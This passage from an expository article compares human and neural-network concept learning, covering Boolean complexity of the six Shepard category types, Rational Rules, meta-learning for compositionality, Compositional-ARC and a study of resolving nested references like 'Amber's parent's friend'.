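People also make more errors as concepts get longer, so a drop in accuracy does not by itself distinguish a network from a person. Psychologists have studied this effect in people since the 1960s, mostly by showing them labelled objects and asking them to work out the concept.

### Six ways to divide eight objects

Three attributes with two values each, such as black or white, square or triangle, and large or small, give eight objects. In 1961, Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins studied the ways of dividing these objects into two categories of four, which fall into six types if one ignores which attribute plays which role. Their experiment had six participants, so Nosofsky, Gluck and colleagues (1994) repeated it with 120 students in *Comparing modes of rule-based classification learning*. The students classified one object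 at a time, with feedback, until they made no errors in 32 consecutive trials or reached 400 trials.

*Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (Feldman, 2000) proposed that the difficulty of each type depends on the length of its shortest formula. The table gives Feldman's lengths, the true minimum lengths, and the students' average error rate over 400 trials. The error rate assumes that students made no errors after learning the category.

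| Type | One of the two categories | Feldman's length | True minimum | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | black | 1 | 1 | 1.0% |
| II | (black AND square) OR (white AND triangle) | 4 | 4 | 3.2% |
| III | (black AND large) OR (square AND small) | 6 | 4 | 6.1% |
| IV | (black AND (square OR large)) OR (square AND large) | 6 | 5 | 6.5% |
| V | (black AND (square OR large)) OR (white AND triangle AND small) | 6 | 6 | 7.5% |
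| VI | an odd number of "black", "square" and "large" are true | 10 | 10 | 14.3% |

To see where the lengths come from, start with a full list of the objects in the Type I category:

(black AND square AND large) OR (black AND square AND small) OR (black AND triangle AND large) OR (black AND triangle AND small)

This has 12 attribute mentions. But every combination of shape and size appears, so neither matters, and the list reduces to "black". The Type II list is equally long:

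(black AND square AND large) OR (black AND square AND small) OR (white AND triangle AND large) OR (white AND triangle AND small)

Only size can be removed here, which leaves "(black AND square) OR (white AND triangle)", with four mentions. This XOR-like category has no shorter formula. Colour alone does not help predict membership, since half of the black objects and half of the white ones belong.

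Feldman found the formulas by approximate methods and missed shorter ones for Types III and IV. With the correct lengths, Types II and III should be equally hard, yet the students made about half as many errors on Type II. That advantage may depend on the instructions people are given. *Complexity Measures and Concept Learning* (Pape, Kurtz and Sayama, 2014) reports later experiments in which Type II was easier than Types III to V only if the instructions encouraged people to look for rules or attend to particular attributes.

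Pape and colleagues also report that Type II can be harder than Types III to V for children, for monkeys, and for adults when the attributes are hard to tell apart, such as the brightness and saturation of a colour. Each type's minimal formula is the same in all these cases, so its length can't fully explain the difficulty.

Feldman's experiments covered 41 types of concept with three or four attributes. People saw all the examples and non-examples of an invented species of amoeba for 10 to 20 seconds, then classified each one from memory. Accuracy fell as the concept's minimal length increased. People also did better when the smaller group was labelled as the examples, even though a concept and its negation have the same minimal length. Together, the two factors explained about half the variation in accuracy.

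### A preference for short rules

One explanation for these results is that people think in an internal language, a "language of thought", and prefer rules that are short in it. Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2008) turned this idea into a model called Rational Rules. A grammar generates possible rules, and longer ones are less probable because they require more choices. The model then weighs each rule against the labelled objects:

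P(rule given the examples) ∝ P(rule) × e^(−b × exceptions)

An exception is an object that the rule misclassifies, and b determines how much exceptions count. In one classic experiment, people saw nine labelled objects, and a rule about a single attribute was right about seven of them. If b is 1, two exceptions reduce the probability of that rule by a factor of about 7. In the model, it still ends up more probable than a rule that fits all nine objects but started out more than seven times less probable.

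With b set to 3, the model's error rates on the six types are 0%, 17%, 24%, 24%, 25% and 48%, which is the order Nosofsky and colleagues found.

The length of a rule depends on the operators in the language. If XOR were a basic operator, Type II would need only two attribute mentions. In 2016, Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman tried to identify which operators people use by comparing the learning curves that different languages predict with those of real learners. They concluded that people use a rich set of Boolean operators rather than a minimal one.

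It is difficult to tell from learning data which operators a learner uses. *Cognitive Thermometers* (Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik, 2026) reviews simulations in which researchers knew the learner's true operators and tried to recover them, succeeding in well under 1% of the simulated experiments. The choice of operators greatly affects how many symbols a concept needs. The 65,536 possible concepts with four attributes need at most eight symbols each in a language with nine operators, but up to 35 in one with only OR and NOT.

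### Whether networks find the same concepts hard

Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik also report that networks trained from scratch generally take more effort to learn Boolean concepts with longer minimal formulas. Language models show a similar pattern with concepts about numbers. In *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning*, Wang, McCoy and Steinert-Threlkeld (2024) gave models 20 examples of how an invented word is used, such as "bnik" in "Alice has bnik of the apples", and asked whether it applied to a new case. The concepts' minimal formulas had one to five operators. Average accuracy fell from 90% on the simplest concepts to 74% on the most complex for Qwen2-72B, and from 83% to 66% for Gemma-2-9B.

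The test did not include the six types or any human participants. Longer concepts may also have been more ambiguous, since every prompt had 20 examples regardless of how many rival rules fit those examples.

In *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks*, Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths (2024) trained a small network on 10,000 concepts drawn from the grammar of Rational Rules, so that it could learn a new concept from a few examples. They then tested it on the six types, and the order of difficulty was roughly the same as for people. On the experiment with nine labelled objects, the network's predictions accounted for 95% of the variation in people's answers, while those of an untrained copy accounted for none. The training concepts already favoured short formulas, so a network can acquire the human pattern from such training but won't necessarily do so without it.

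### Excusing errors in people and in networks

Feldman's participants had to remember up to 16 objects after a brief look, and the students in the 1994 study could spend 400 trials on one category. Some of their errors must have come from forgetting or fatigue. Defenders of human systematicity therefore distinguish competence, the rules a person has, from performance, what the person does with limited memory, time and attention. Fodor and Pylyshyn used this distinction to explain why people fail to understand some nested sentences.

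If limited memory excuses people's errors at depth, researchers have to check whether a similar limit explains a network's errors, as the token limit did for GPT-4o's errors on the invented operator ZENT. They should also compare people and models under similar conditions. Someone with pencil and paper can work through a concept of depth 20, and is best compared with a model that uses a chain of thought. A model's direct answer is more like a person's quick judgement.

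The excuse also needs evidence when applied to people, because some human errors come from having the wrong rule. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) applied the same error analysis to people and reasoning models. Both were given ARC puzzles, which require inferring a transformation from a few pairs of coloured grids and applying it to a new grid. For each wrong answer, a language model proposed small edits to a correct program, and the researchers kept the edited programs that produced exactly that wrong answer.

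This worked for about half of the wrong answers from both people and models. On one set of puzzles, the programs that matched people's errors were 19% shorter than the correct ones. When the researchers applied the same procedure to correct answers, the programs were only 5% shorter, so the method alone does not explain the difference. Both people and models oversimplified and adopted rules that fitted only some of the examples. How much the models simplified depended on their reasoning effort.

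These results suggest that some human errors are not slips in applying the right rule. They do not show how common slips are, because LeGris and colleagues first removed answers that looked like procedural mistakes. The puzzles also require people to infer a rule, and someone who infers the wrong rule might still evaluate a stated one correctly.

### Practice at combining new words

One way to reduce the effect of memory is to leave the examples on the screen, as Zhou, Feinman and Lake (2024) did in *Compositional diversity in visual concept learning*. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, did the same when they compared people with a network on an invented language. Its words stand for coloured circles or for operations on them:

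- "dax" is red, "wif" is green and "lug" is blue
- "dax fep" is red, red, red
- "wif blicket dax" is green, red, green
- "dax kiki lug" is blue, red, because "kiki" reverses the order of its two sides

"Wif blicket dax kiki lug" is therefore blue, green, red, green. People studied 14 phrases with their meanings and then interpreted 10 new ones.

The network was a small transformer with 1.4 million parameters. Lake and Baroni trained it by a method they call meta-learning for compositionality:

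1. A program invents a language with random words and operations.
2. The network receives a set of example phrases with their meanings, together with a new phrase.
3. It produces a meaning for the new phrase, and training moves its answer closer to a target.
4. The next round uses a different language, so the network cannot rely on memorised meanings.

Training used 100,000 such languages. Most targets were correct answers, but some were mistakes of the kinds people make, such as translating every word into a single circle. The table compares 25 people with the most systematic of ten trained networks:

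| | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| All new phrases | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Phrases with longer outputs than any studied | 72.5% | 77.8% |

The close match in overall accuracy is less impressive than it looks because the training targets contained mistakes at about the human rate. The network scored 100% when it gave its most probable answer instead of sampling from its possible answers. This score is stronger evidence of systematicity because the test language was not used in training. Lake and Baroni also excluded five of the original 30 participants for missing attention checks, so the human score comes from a selected group.

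The second row does not show that the network can produce outputs longer than any it was trained on. The outputs were longer than those in the 14 studied examples, but training had included outputs of up to eight circles in other languages. People had also encountered much longer sequences outside the experiment.

SCAN and COGS do have such cutoffs. After training in which the meanings of words kept changing, the networks had error rates below 1% on new uses of words, but they failed every time on SCAN's length split and on the three kinds of COGS sentence with new structures. Lake and Baroni conclude that the method works when a new problem resembles the training problems as a whole, even if the particular phrase is new. The training gave the networks systematicity in the use of words but not productivity, so practice at one does not automatically produce the other.

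### From two transformations to three

Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional-ARC*, applied the same training method to pictures. An object's shape, colour or proximity to a particular neighbour can each trigger a transformation. For example, L-shaped objects might move down, green ones might flip, and those near a grey object might grow. The network receives examples of single transformations and of pairs, and then must apply all three at once.

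| Model | After examples of one and two transformations | After examples of the same three |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained by meta-learning, 5.7 million parameters | 78.3% | 99.9% |
| ARC-trained language model, 8 billion parameters | 0.7% | 95.7% |
| The same model, after further training on the test's examples | 78.2% | – |
| o3-mini, low effort | 0.5% | 64.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.7% | 30.1% |
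| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 22.3% |

The last column shows that o3-mini could often carry out three transformations when they were shown together, so difficulty with grids explains only part of its failure to combine them. The comparison between the small network and the general-purpose models is uneven, because the small network had trained on about 83,000 rounds of this task while the others had only a prompt. The 8-billion-parameter model caught up with the small network after training on the examples in the test.

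The small network's training also included other combinations of three transformations, such as moving, rotating and flipping. The test replaced one transformation in the set, so combining three was new relative to the examples but not to the network's training. In a harder version, Mondorf and colleagues removed the examples of pairs, so the network had to go straight from single transformations to three. Its average accuracy across four versions of the dataset fell from 87% to 21%.

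### Amber's parent's friend

In *Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength* (Evelo, Fowlie and Paperno, 2026), people and language models interpreted phrases such as "Amber's parent's friend". They received a list of the relationships among six people. One task was to name the person the phrase referred to, and the other was to write the phrase as a formula, such as friend(parent(amber)). In half of the questions, arbitrary letters replaced the names and relations.

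Evelo and colleagues report that people were better at naming the person (82.8% against 71.1%) and models were better at writing the formula (95.0% against 79.8%). However, people answered only questions with two relations, while the averages for the five models include questions with up to five. Separating the lengths changes the picture:

| | Naming the person | Writing the formula |
|---|---|---|
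| People, two relations | 83% | 71% |
| Models, two relations | 90% | 96% |
| Models, five relations | 71% | 94% |

At the same length, the models did better than people on both tasks. People's trouble with formulas came almost entirely from the arbitrary letters. They wrote 89% of the formulas correctly with ordinary words, but 53% with letters. The human figures come from 32 people who each answered eight questions, after the researchers excluded eight others who made mistakes on single relations. The study has no human answers to longer phrases, so it cannot show whether people's accuracy falls more slowly than the models' as phrases get longer.

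The two tasks help separate competence from performance in the models. With arbitrary letters, Qwen2.5-32B wrote about 95% of the formulas correctly at both lengths, so it could still represent the nesting of the longer phrases. But its accuracy at naming the person fell from 88% with two relations to 25% with five, where guessing would score 17%. If it had made independent errors at the same rate per relation, it would have scored about 72%, so occasional slips are not enough to explain its failure. A version of the model trained further in step-by-step reasoning fell only from 85% to 78%, so a fixed limit of the network's design did not cause the failure.
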